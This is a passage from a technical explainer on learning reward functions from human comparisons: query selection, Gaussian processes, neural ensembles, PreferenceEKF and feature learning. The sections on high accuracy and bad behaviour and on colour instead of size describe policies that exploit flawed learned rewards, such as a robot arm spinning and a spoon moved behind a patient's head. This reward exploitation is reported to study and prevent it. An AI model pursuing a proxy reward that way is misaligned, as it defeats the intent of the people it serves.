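As before, h is the entropy of a two-way choice. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and m is the person's average uncertainty. To compute m, the team replaced the entropy curve with a bell curve of nearly the same shape, because the bell curve's average over a normal distribution has a simple formula.

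The variance g is the sum of the two rewards' variances minus twice their covariance. If two behaviours are alike, g can be small even when both rewards are very uncertain. For speeds 0.5 and 0.6 under the original kernel, g is only 0.08, so by the formula, comparing them yields just 0.03 bits of information.

Suppose σ = 1, the predicted rewards are equal and g = 4. The first term is 1 bit because both answers are equally likely. With c = 2.18, m is √(2.18/10.18) = 0.46, so the gain is about 0.54 bits. If g = 0, as when the program shows the same behaviour twice, m is 1 and the gain is zero, so the rule avoids the flaw in volume removal.

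However, the published formula has a mistake. The answer model adds noise with variance 2σ² to the reward gap. The first term uses that variance, but the derivation of m uses σ². Replacing σ² with 2σ² throughout m makes the two terms consistent. The table compares the results for σ = 1.

| Predicted reward gap | Variance g | Published formula (bits) | Consistent formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
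| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The most important row is the bottom one, where the gap is already known exactly. The answer can't add anything, but the published formula still assigns the query a quarter of a bit of information. A program using that formula would sometimes waste a question. The 2020 paper and the later journal version contain the same formula. If the experiments also used it, the corrected formula might save somewhat more queries than reported.

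The kernel also changes which queries the program chooses. In the cup example, the program with a linear reward kept comparing the two extreme speeds. With the Gaussian process and the reward fixed at speed 0, the most informative first query compares speeds of about 0.36 and 1, for which g is 1.28, compared with 1.00 for the two extremes. Later answers reduce the uncertainty around the speeds the person has already compared, so queries about other speeds become relatively more informative.

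### Three simulated robots

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method in simulation as well as in the mini-golf study. They used three tasks:

- **Driver:** a car reacts to another car that cuts in front of it. The four features are the distance to the other car, speed, heading and distance to the nearest lane centre.
- **Tosser:** a robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets. The two features are how far the capsule travels and how often it flips.
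- **Swimmer:** a robot with three links swims across a plane. The team designed no features for it and used ten raw quantities, such as joint angles, velocities and torques, averaged over time.

The simulated people answered with probit noise. Their true rewards were either linear or degree-two polynomials, with random coefficients. The team ran each setting five times with up to 200 queries. They measured how often each learned reward predicted the right answer and the probability it assigned to that answer.

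When the true reward was a polynomial, the Gaussian process learned better than the linear model on all three tasks. The linear model's results varied widely from run to run because only some of the random polynomials were nearly linear. Choosing queries by information gain clearly beat choosing them at random on all three tasks.

When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process caught up with the linear model on Driver and Tosser but not on Swimmer. It was still improving on Swimmer after 200 queries, and Bıyık and colleagues attribute the lag to the ten features. The 2020 paper covered only Driver and Tosser, so the weakness on Swimmer first appeared in the journal version.

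These results show that a Gaussian process beats a linear reward in the raw features when the true reward is curved, but the team did not compare it with a linear reward with all degree-two terms added. That model could represent every true reward in these simulations exactly, with 5 weights for Tosser, 14 for Driver and 65 for Swimmer. The Gaussian process has the advantage that nobody has to know the degree in advance, and real preferences are unlikely to be exact polynomials. Five runs per setting are also too few to measure small differences.

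Park and Collins used a Gaussian process that assumed smooth rewards, and most of their simulated users had such rewards. Park and Collins also tested three other kinds of user, whose rewards were rougher functions, polynomials or random neural networks. After 1,000 queries chosen by their own rule, the average error on new comparisons was between 6.4% and 7.7% for all four groups. A moderate mismatch between the kernel and the users' rewards therefore did little harm, at least with that many answers.

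### Time and the number of answers

The full method is slow to choose queries. In Bıyık and colleagues' experiments, choosing one query took an average of 83.4 seconds for Driver, 83.9 for Tosser and 81.7 for Swimmer, because the program scored every pair from 1,000 stored trajectories. At that rate, choosing 200 queries takes about four and a half hours. Choosing a query at random took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

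The number of features barely affected the time per query, but the number of answers already collected probably did. Each average has a standard deviation of about 35 seconds over the 200 queries. A steady rise from about 23 seconds at the start to about 144 at the end would produce that average and spread, although the team doesn't report times for individual queries. They say that going beyond 200 queries would take too long.

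A Gaussian process should need more computation as answers accumulate, because its covariance matrix covers every behaviour that has appeared in a query, whereas a linear model with four weights keeps the same four. After N answers, the matrix has up to 2N rows and 2N columns, which means up to 160,000 entries after 200 answers and 400 million after 10,000. The work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of rows, so 50 times as many answers take 125,000 times as much work.

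One solution is to summarise the reward by its values at a fixed number M of representative behaviours, called *inducing points*. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) uses this method to combine an expert's comparisons of designs with direct measurements of the designs' performance. Fitting the model to n answers and measurements takes work proportional to nM² + M³, which grows linearly with n. For 10,000 comparisons and 100 inducing points, that is about 100 million steps, compared with 8 trillion for inverting the full matrix. However, the learned reward can't contain more detail than 100 points can describe.

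Park and Collins fix the size of the model differently, by approximating the Gaussian process with a weighted sum of 256 cosine waves that have random directions, frequencies and offsets. The waves have similar values at similar behaviours, and the sum of the products of their values at two behaviours approximates the kernel with a typical error of about 0.05. The program only has to learn the 256 weights, however many answers it receives.

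This turns the Gaussian process back into a linear reward, with features that don't have to be designed by hand. The posterior can be computed with the same kind of fixed-size calculation as in the linear case, and the prior over the weights keeps the reward smooth. Park and Collins's program took 0.78 seconds on a single processor thread to choose a query by information gain. This isn't fairly comparable with the 82 to 84 seconds of Bıyık and colleagues, because Park and Collins choose only one new behaviour per query, to compare with the one the user has just tried, so their program has far fewer candidates to score.

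### More features, less similarity

Faster computation does not solve the problem seen in Swimmer. The kernel generalises from one behaviour to another according to the distance between them, and distances grow as features are added. The table gives the kernel value for two behaviours at a typical distance, assuming each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and θ stays at 4.

| Features | Typical similarity |
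|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

With ten features, an answer about one behaviour provides almost no information about most others. A linear reward avoids this problem because each answer about speed changes the predicted reward of every behaviour that differs in speed.

Reducing θ to 0.4 restores the similarity for ten features to 0.51. But two behaviours that differ only in speed, one at 0 and the other at 1, then have a similarity of 0.67. The starting distribution makes a sharp peak at a middle speed very unlikely, so the program needs more answers to learn one. The designer can choose a reward that generalises widely or one that bends sharply, but learning one that bends sharply in ten directions takes many answers.

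Many features also make it harder to choose queries. If almost all behaviours are unrelated, almost every pair of unfamiliar behaviours has the same large g, so information gain barely distinguishes between them. Park and Collins found that information gain needed more queries than random querying at their highest number of outcomes, and they suggest a related reason. In their explanation, the sampled reward functions disagree in regions with few answers because they extrapolate differently, and information gain favours queries that would resolve these disagreements even when doing so helps little elsewhere.

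A kernel with a separate θ for each feature, like the one Haltia and colleagues use, can help when only a few features matter. When a feature's θ is close to zero, differences in that feature barely reduce the similarity, so the program can in effect ignore it. But the program has to learn from the data which features to ignore, which is hardest early on, when there are few answers.

Recent work has not removed the limit. Menn and colleagues report that most high-dimensional methods assume that only a few directions matter, and that methods which work in the full space "remain limited". They instead search near the best behaviour found so far, which suits a program that needs only one good setting.

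The designer also still has to choose the features, because a Gaussian process is no better than a linear reward at representing a preference that depends on something the features leave out. The Swimmer features, for example, are averages over time, so they can't distinguish a robot that starts fast and slows down from one that starts slow and speeds up. Bıyık and colleagues consider it unrealistic to use the whole trajectory as the features, because it contains far too many numbers.

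In tests with ten outcomes, Park and Collins found that hiding relevant outcomes from the program increased its error sharply, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. They advise designers to keep any feature that might plausibly matter, but not to add every available measurement.

### Linear or not?

The linear model did better than the Gaussian process on Swimmer when the true reward was linear and worse when it was curved, so Bıyık and colleagues suggest using both. The program would keep a probability that the person's reward is linear, update it after each answer, and use it to choose queries. They proposed this as future work in 2020 and again in the journal version.

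Before each answer, both models would predict it. The program would then multiply the odds in favour of the linear model by the probability that model gave the actual answer, divided by the probability the Gaussian process gave it. If these probabilities are typically 0.9 and 0.7, ten answers move the odds from 50:50 to about 92:8 in favour of the linear model. The program would then learn nearly as fast as a linear model while keeping the Gaussian process available.

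The choice of queries matters more. In the cup example, both models could explain the answers to comparisons of the two extreme speeds. The program would therefore have to include information about which model is right in the information gain, so that comparisons of 0.5 with each extreme score well.

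## Neural network rewards with approximate uncertainty

A Gaussian process depends on features that a designer has chosen, and it learns slowly when there are many. A neural network can take raw inputs, such as joint angles or camera images, and form its own features during training. But choosing queries requires a sample of reward functions that fit the answers so far, and nobody can draw that sample accurately for a network of useful size. Programs therefore use approximations that take less computation, and some of these choose worse queries than random selection.

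### Why the linear recipe fails

For a linear reward, the random walk over the weights works because the posterior has a single peak. A network's posterior has many. Take the person who likes a handover speed of 0.5. A network with two hidden units can represent this preference as

R(x) = −max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − x)

The first unit penalises speeds above 0.5 and the second speeds below it. Swapping the two units gives a different list of weights but the same reward, so both lists fit the answers equally well. Halfway between the two lists, each unit multiplies x by 0 and adds 0, so the reward is zero at every speed. The posterior therefore has two equally high peaks with a dip between them, which a log-concave distribution can't have.

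These copies do no harm, but networks can also fit the same answers with rewards that differ on behaviours nobody has compared yet. A selection rule needs information about those differences, and a random walk that stays near one peak can miss many of them.

A normal distribution around one peak would at least describe the uncertainty nearby, but its covariance matrix quickly becomes too large as the network grows. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses a fairly ordinary reward network with five hidden layers. The matrix for the roughly 174,000 connections between those layers alone would have 30 billion entries and fill about 120 gigabytes.

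### Substitutes for the posterior

The most common substitute for the exact posterior is an ensemble. The program trains, say, five networks on the same answers, each starting from different random weights, and treats each network as one sample from the posterior. The networks should agree wherever the answers determine the reward, and they may differ elsewhere. However, they may vary less than samples from the true posterior would, and each extra network adds to the training time.

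Dropout needs only one network. The program switches off a random share of the units (30% in Zhou and Biyik's experiments) at each training step and again for each prediction. Each random pattern gives a slightly different reward, so 100 samples take 100 quick predictions and no extra training. But the designer fixes the share of units switched off, so the spread between samples depends partly on that setting and may not shrink properly as answers accumulate. Zhou and Biyik cite two earlier studies that found dropout a poor approximation of the posterior.

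The Laplace approximation works as it does for a Gaussian process, with a normal distribution centred on the trained network's weights. It captures uncertainty only around the peak that training reached, and large networks need further approximations because the covariance matrix is so large. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the method to language models. In one mode, the algorithm compares the current best response with the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain.

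A program can also treat only the last layer as uncertain. That layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so if those outputs stay fixed, the reward is linear again and the posterior over the last layer's weights has one peak. Random-walk sampling then works, although Zhou and Biyik's version still takes 520 steps after every answer. But the program treats its learned features as certain, even when it learned them from only a few answers.

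Subspace methods let every weight in the network vary, but only along a few hundred directions. Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF is one such method.

### Ties in the vote

The simplest selection rule is a vote among the networks. If a share p of them prefers A, the *disagreement* score is p(1 − p), which is the variance of the votes. With five networks, p is a multiple of 0.2, so the score can only be 0, 0.16 or 0.24. In a pool of 150,000 pairs, thousands may tie for the top score, and the program must choose among them arbitrarily. Three networks allow two scores, and seven allow four.

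The vote also ignores how confident each network is. The table gives three possible queries for an ensemble of five.

| Probability of A under the five networks | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.0003 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The top query could be a pair of nearly identical behaviours. It ties with the middle query and ranks above the bottom one, which provides over a thousand times as much information. Volume removal has the same weakness. Using the variance of the probabilities instead of the votes would break most of the ties and put these three queries in the right order, with no extra training.

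### Christiano and colleagues, 2017

Shin and colleagues took the voting rule from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds. A policy (the program that controls the robot or player) was trained to maximise the learned reward while people compared clips of its recent behaviour. Their answers were used to train three reward networks, each on its own random resample. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three networks' predictions varied most.

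With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well in all eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Results were mixed in the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 answers each. In Qbert, for example, the player trained on human answers never got past the first level. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 answers that took one person less than an hour to give.

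Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, using simulated answers, to find out which parts mattered. On some tasks, the program did better with random queries than with queries chosen by disagreement. They call the disagreement rule "a crude approximation" and suggest that future work should estimate the value of each answer instead. Three networks can give only two disagreement scores, so ties could explain why the rule might not help, but not why it made results worse. One possible cause is that the networks disagreed most about odd clips that had little to do with doing the task well.

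The timing of the queries also mattered. When the program sent all its queries at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

The team saw little to gain from reducing the number of queries further. For an Atari game, 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. These figures are based on answers that take three to five seconds each. With an exoskeleton, where each answer takes two minutes, 5,500 answers would take 183 hours.

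### Disagreement against random querying

Shin and colleagues tested query selection rules on recorded data. Their method takes queries from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, learns a reward, and trains a policy on the same recordings without interacting with the environment. They first found that the reward hardly mattered in many standard benchmarks, because the training method largely imitates the recordings. For example, a hopping robot trained on expert recordings scored 572 with the true reward and 617 with a constant reward. They therefore focused on five tasks in which an uninformative reward lowered the score by at least 20%.

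The table gives the results for an ensemble of seven networks and for dropout with 30 samples. A score of 100 matches training on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
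| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random querying on four of the five tasks. The paper's discussion says all five, but random querying did best on the traffic task. Dropout did worse than random querying in nine of its ten results. However, each score is an average of only three runs, and the ranking changed when the team trained the policies with a different algorithm. With that algorithm, ensemble disagreement scored 54.8 on the small maze and random querying scored 87.0.

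The learned rewards also predicted new comparisons more accurately when the program chose its queries by ensemble disagreement. On the traffic task, accuracy after ten rounds was 88%, compared with 84% for random querying, but random querying led to the better policy.

Shin and colleagues then collected answers from six people, who each compared 100 random pairs of trajectories in the medium maze. Retraining an ensemble between questions takes too long to do with a person waiting, so each method picked 15 queries afterwards from the 100 that person had already answered. The average score was 119.75 with random querying and 117.25 with ensemble disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When the team pooled all 600 answers, the scores were 122.5 with random querying and 122.6 with ensemble disagreement.

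The team attributes the result to the small pools, since a large pool is more likely to contain unusually informative pairs. That is plausible, but querying by disagreement only matched random querying when the pool was six times as large. The test did show that a network can learn a usable reward for this maze from 15 answers by one person.

### PreferenceEKF

PreferenceEKF keeps one network and a small normal distribution over ways to change it. It works in four steps:

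1. The program trains the network on eight answered queries for 420 steps of gradient descent. It ignores the first 20 steps and then saves the weights at every second step, which gives 200 snapshots.
2. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in which a set of points varies, turns the snapshots into 200 directions. The program can now describe a network by a list z of 200 numbers, which say how far to move from the last snapshot along each direction.
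3. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean and covariance of z.
4. The program draws 100 lists z, converts each one into a full network, and uses these networks to find the query with the highest information gain.

With 200 directions, the covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries. The method relies on earlier evidence that networks have far more weights than they need, so a good solution usually exists within a much smaller space. The program can't learn a reward that requires a change outside those directions. The method therefore also restricts the reward class, although the restriction comes from training rather than from a designer. The team found that random directions work about as well if there are enough of them, and that the method then needs no warm-up answers.

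Engineers use Kalman filters to track things like a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. Here the unknown position is z, and the measurement y is 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B. The program predicts a probability ŷ for A and approximates its dependence on z by a straight line around the current mean. If H is the list of slopes, Σ the covariance and V the assumed noise, the update is

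K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V)

new mean = old mean + K·(y − ŷ)

new covariance = Σ − K·H·Σ

An unexpected answer moves the mean a long way, especially along directions that are still uncertain and that affect the prediction. This update uses only the latest answer, while the other four methods retrain on all the answers so far.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose z has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward gap between A and B is 2z. Then ŷ and the slope are both 0.5. Zhou and Biyik set the noise variance V to 0.07. If the person picks A, the filter's mean rises to 0.78 and its variance falls to 0.22. The exact Bradley-Terry update gives a mean of 0.61 and a variance of 0.63, so the filter is overconfident. Zhou and Biyik reduce the error by recomputing the linear approximation around the new estimate five times, which gives a mean of 0.76 and a variance of 0.44. Some overconfidence remains because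 V is 0.07, while the variance of an answer with even odds is 0.25. Zhou and Biyik chose the noise settings by trial and found that the results were sensitive to them. With those settings, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of five methods tested on one task, so its predicted probabilities were reasonably accurate in practice.

The main experiments covered 12 tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. In each task, the program chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs after the eight warm-up answers, and the team repeated this with 12 random seeds. Simulated people answered the queries and made mistakes roughly 5% to 15% of the time. PreferenceEKF took about 12 minutes and was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five. The Laplace approximation took almost six hours, and last-layer sampling took 13. When the team limited every method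 to the same amount of computing per answer, ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn the preferences.

Zhou and Biyik compared three rules for selecting queries: information gain, disagreement, and choosing the query with the most uncertain answer. Information gain was the only rule that did at least about as well as random querying for all five methods. The table shows how much it improved on random querying, measured by average prediction quality over the 60 queries.

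| Method | Improvement over random querying | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing queries therefore helped the ensemble most and made no statistically significant difference for PreferenceEKF or dropout. When both methods chose their queries, PreferenceEKF was ahead of the ensemble by 0.05. Choosing queries improved PreferenceEKF by 0.01, so with random queries it was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen queries.

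The ensemble was weak partly because it was small. In a smaller test, an ensemble of five networks gave the person's actual answers a typical probability of 0.60, while an ensemble of 100 gave them 0.73. With five samples, PreferenceEKF gave them 0.80 and dropout gave them 0.46, slightly worse than a coin toss.

All these results come from simulated answers, and mostly from small networks. When Zhou and Biyik switched to human answers from a crowdsourced dataset, no method predicted them well, and choosing queries did no better than random querying for any of the five methods. They suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a normal distribution can't represent because it has only one peak, and they present the method as a way to learn from a single person. But they didn't test it on answers from one real person, so the cause is uncertain.

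For camera images, the team needed 150 warm-up answers and an image network already trained on photographs. They applied the filter only to a small network on top of that one. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

### How many answers a network needs

In experiments on control tasks, neural networks needed far fewer comparisons than the tens of thousands suggested by their reputation and by the earlier parameter count (about 27,000 answers). Shin and colleagues nearly matched the true reward's result on the small maze with 15 answers, Zhou and Biyik used 68 per task, and Christiano and colleagues used 700 for a simulated robot. Even the Atari players, which learned from screen images, took only 5,500.

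The smallest query counts come from favourable conditions. The recordings already contained reasonable behaviour, the inputs were short lists of positions and speeds, and in many such benchmarks even a poor reward gives a decent policy. Zhou and Biyik found that all five methods led to policies of similar quality, although the methods' predictions differed widely. Christiano and colleagues' robots learned to move from scratch, so 700 queries is a more realistic figure for teaching a new behaviour.

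### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Even tens of thousands of answers don't guarantee a good reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. The networks' inputs included everything that determined the true reward. The team then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

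| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, where the learned reward predicts comparisons well but leads to bad behaviour when a policy maximises it. The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the policy training was not at fault. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. High speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data, so the network had learned a small bonus for speed. The policy collected a very large bonus by spinning much faster than any arm in the data.

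In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost every recording. The network learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a small distance between them. Both decrease as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

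The comparisons contained less information than their number suggests. Exactly 52,326 pairs can be formed from 324 trajectories, and the sizes of the team's two smaller datasets match the number of pairs from 40 and 120 trajectories. Consistent answers can reveal at most the order of the 324 trajectories, which takes about 2,240 bits to specify. The test comparisons came from 60 more trajectories of the same kind, so they couldn't expose the problem.

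More data and larger networks did not reliably help. With noisy answers, one reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. Changing the inputs had a much larger effect. Removing irrelevant ones, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. Hiding the food particles from the reward network cut the success rate in feeding from 97% to 4%. In the scratching task, performance rose sharply only with an added input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

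A linear reward on the signed difference would make the same mistake with the spoon, and no number of answers could correct it. A network can represent the right reward, but learning it requires comparisons that distinguish it from the wrong one. One comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would contradict the learned reward. This is a strong reason to keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did, because a policy that exploits an error produces the clips that reveal it.

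### Colour instead of size

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for rewards that rely on such accidental correlations. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem in language reward models, which can rely on the length or style of a response.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created a correlation of this kind. A simulated robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue. A reward network trained on 1,000 comparisons predicted 98% of new ones correctly. Swapping the colours reduced its accuracy to 54%. For a network that learned from images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the network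 usually scored the wrong cube higher.

Query selection can't solve this problem if colour and size match in every available pair, because no answer can separate them. An ensemble may not reveal the problem either, since all its networks can rely on colour and therefore agree. Hwang and colleagues found that increasing comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods that learned from answers alone.

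ReCouPLe uses a reason for each answer, such as "the cube is larger", as well as the answer itself. A fixed language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward network represents trajectories. ReCouPLe then splits each trajectory's representation into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it. Training pushes the first part to explain the person's choice and the second part to give both options the same reward.

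When the network learned picking together with a placing task in which the larger cube was blue, its accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 60% without reasons and 82% with them. With 2,000 comparisons per task, the version with reasons reached 91%. When only a quarter of the answers came with a reason, accuracy was 78%. But a program generated all the reasons, and they were always correct. People may give vague or mistaken reasons, and giving a reason takes longer than choosing between two options.

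## Learning the features first, then querying for their weights

Fifteen comparisons carry at most 15 bits. That is too little to teach a network both what to notice in a behaviour and how much one person cares about each thing, but only the second has to come from that person. A program can learn the features from data that is cheap or already collected, such as other people's answers. If it then keeps the features fixed, the new person's reward is linear again:

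R(A) = w·φ(A)

Here φ is a trained network that turns behaviour A into a short list of numbers. The program can sample the posterior over w and choose queries as it would with hand-made features, however large the network is. By the earlier bit count, learning the weights to a precision of 0.1 takes at least 17 answers with six features, and at least 13,600 with the 4,096 numbers that the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA computes for a response.

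### Features from one person's answers

The driving study by Katz and colleagues shows how hard it is to learn the features and the weights from the same person. Their extra feature came from a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, whose inputs were the car's sideways position, distance to the other car, heading and speed. The team fitted the network's 601 parameters and the weights of all five features to 70 of each driver's 100 answers, and used the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs. The program had chosen all 100 queries using only the hand-made features, so none targeted what those features missed.

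The learned feature made the driving more personal. With only the hand-made features, the best trajectories for 14 of the 15 drivers were almost identical, but they varied once the learned feature was added. However, a network can't learn a preference that depends on information missing from its inputs. This network received only the distance to the other car, so it couldn't distinguish being in front from being behind. When the team added an input that shows whether the gap is growing, one driver's feature showed a preference for being in front.

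*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) presents a method that learns features an engineer can read. The reward function is a tree of yes-or-no tests on the current situation, such as whether the goal is less than 1.16 away, and each leaf has its own reward. A trajectory's features are the numbers of time steps it spends in each leaf. If three leaves have rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and a trajectory spends 3, 2 and 5 steps in them, its total reward is 2. The reward is linear in these counts, but the program chooses where to put the thresholds. In the kidney example, it could learn the cut-off at age 50 from the answers.

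The tree grows as answers arrive:

1. The program estimates one score for each trajectory from the comparisons.
2. It spreads each score evenly over the trajectory's time steps. The reward of a leaf is the average of the shares that fall in it.
3. It splits leaves, each time choosing the split that best separates high shares from low ones, until the tree reaches a maximum size.
4. It undoes the splits one at a time and keeps the tree with the lowest prediction error plus a penalty for each leaf.

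To choose queries, the program adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each trajectory's estimated score and samples pairs in proportion to their combined total. This favours trajectories that may be very good, including those whose estimated scores are too high.

Bewley and Lecue used 600 to 620 answers per task, which would take one person about an hour to give. With simulated answers, the resulting policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in four simulated tasks. With answers pooled from 62 people about recorded trajectories, the policies for a moon lander and a pendulum did well, but those for a maze and a car failed. In most successful recordings of the car task, the car drove straight ahead, so the tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor, and the trained car sometimes did not move towards its goal. Tien and colleagues' networks made similar mistakes, but an engineer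 could find the faulty splits in Bewley and Lecue's tree by reading it.

The timing of the answers mattered too. When one person taught the lander during training, the first reward function rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the lander crashed. Spreading the same number of answers over more of the training produced a tree that penalised fast descents.

### Features from other people's exploration

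Users produce useful data when they try out a robot's options. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, asked 25 people to design signals for a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. The signals combined screen videos, sounds and head movements from a database of over 8,000 options. An interface showed up to a hundred options at a time, and people picked the ones that looked interesting to try on the robot. On average, each person tried about 73 options and spent nine seconds on each, while answering a query took 27 seconds.

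Their method, CLEA, assumes that the options someone tried have something in common that the ignored ones lack. It repeatedly takes two options from one of these groups and one from the other, and trains the features to reduce

max(d(same group) − d(different groups) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two options' features and α is a margin. With α = 1, distances of 1 and 4 give a loss of zero, while distances of 1 and 1.5 give 0.5, so training pushes the two groups further apart. The program also takes pairs from the ignored group, although people may have ignored those options for unrelated reasons.

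The team then had 42 new people each rank five behaviours at a time, ten times. Using a linear reward, the team measured how closely the learned weights pointed towards the features of each person's favourite behaviour. The table gives the average alignment over 100 comparisons with eight features, where 1 is perfect. An autoencoder is a network that learns features by compressing behaviours and reconstructing them.

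| Signal | Exploration only | Exploration plus an autoencoder (better of two versions) | Best method without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen video | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Sound | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Head movement | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Some version of CLEA did best in 13 of the 15 combinations of signal type and number of features. But no single version was best throughout, so a designer would need test data to choose one. Dennler and colleagues explain the reversal for head movements by noting that gestures of fear and excitement involve similar joint positions, so an autoencoder gives them similar features even though people see them as very different.

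New people ranked the behaviours, but the robot and the kinds of signal were the same. The program also chose behaviours for them to rank that were similar to the first group's designs, so someone with quite different taste may never have seen what they wanted.

### Features from earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers has data that could help it learn to open doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use such data to find good starting parameters ψ for a reward network. Their method is based on MAML, a general algorithm for learning from few examples, and minimises

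Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the set of comparisons for earlier task i, L is the prediction error and α is the step size. The expression inside is the error after one training step on that task, so the algorithm looks for parameters from which a little training goes a long way. For a new task, the program fits the network to the new answers, and each time more arrive it starts again from ψ. All the parameters can change, so this method does not fix the features, but it does make rewards like those of the earlier tasks much easier to learn.

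The team compared their method with PEBBLE, which trains an ensemble of reward networks from scratch for each task, on six simulated tasks with a robot arm. Their method used 200 answers for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. These were a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets. Except on the button task, the method's policies performed as well as those trained on the true reward.

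The factor of 20 excludes the pre-training data, which covered ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons in all. That is about 16 times the number of answers saved on the six new tasks. A program generated these labels from known reward functions at almost no cost, but a company without such functions would have to get the labels from people or existing policies.

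All the answers in the six-task comparison were artificial as well. In the tests with people, one expert gave between 36 and 100 answers per task, and three more people tried the simplest arm task with 48 answers each. All four got better results with the pre-trained network than with PEBBLE. The team chose new queries by ensemble disagreement, which helped on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. People often couldn't tell the two clips apart, so the team let them skip queries and drew half the queries for the window and door tasks at random.

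Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. In a reaching task, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from the target on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. That is a clear improvement, but the average error was still above the team's success threshold of 2.5 centimetres.

### Features from earlier users

Companies that run language models have comparisons from many users, but only a few from each. *Reward factorisation* learns features from all the users and a separate list of weights for each one:

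Rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ·φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and u the user. All users share φ. For a new user, the program keeps φ fixed and fits wᵤ by logistic regression.

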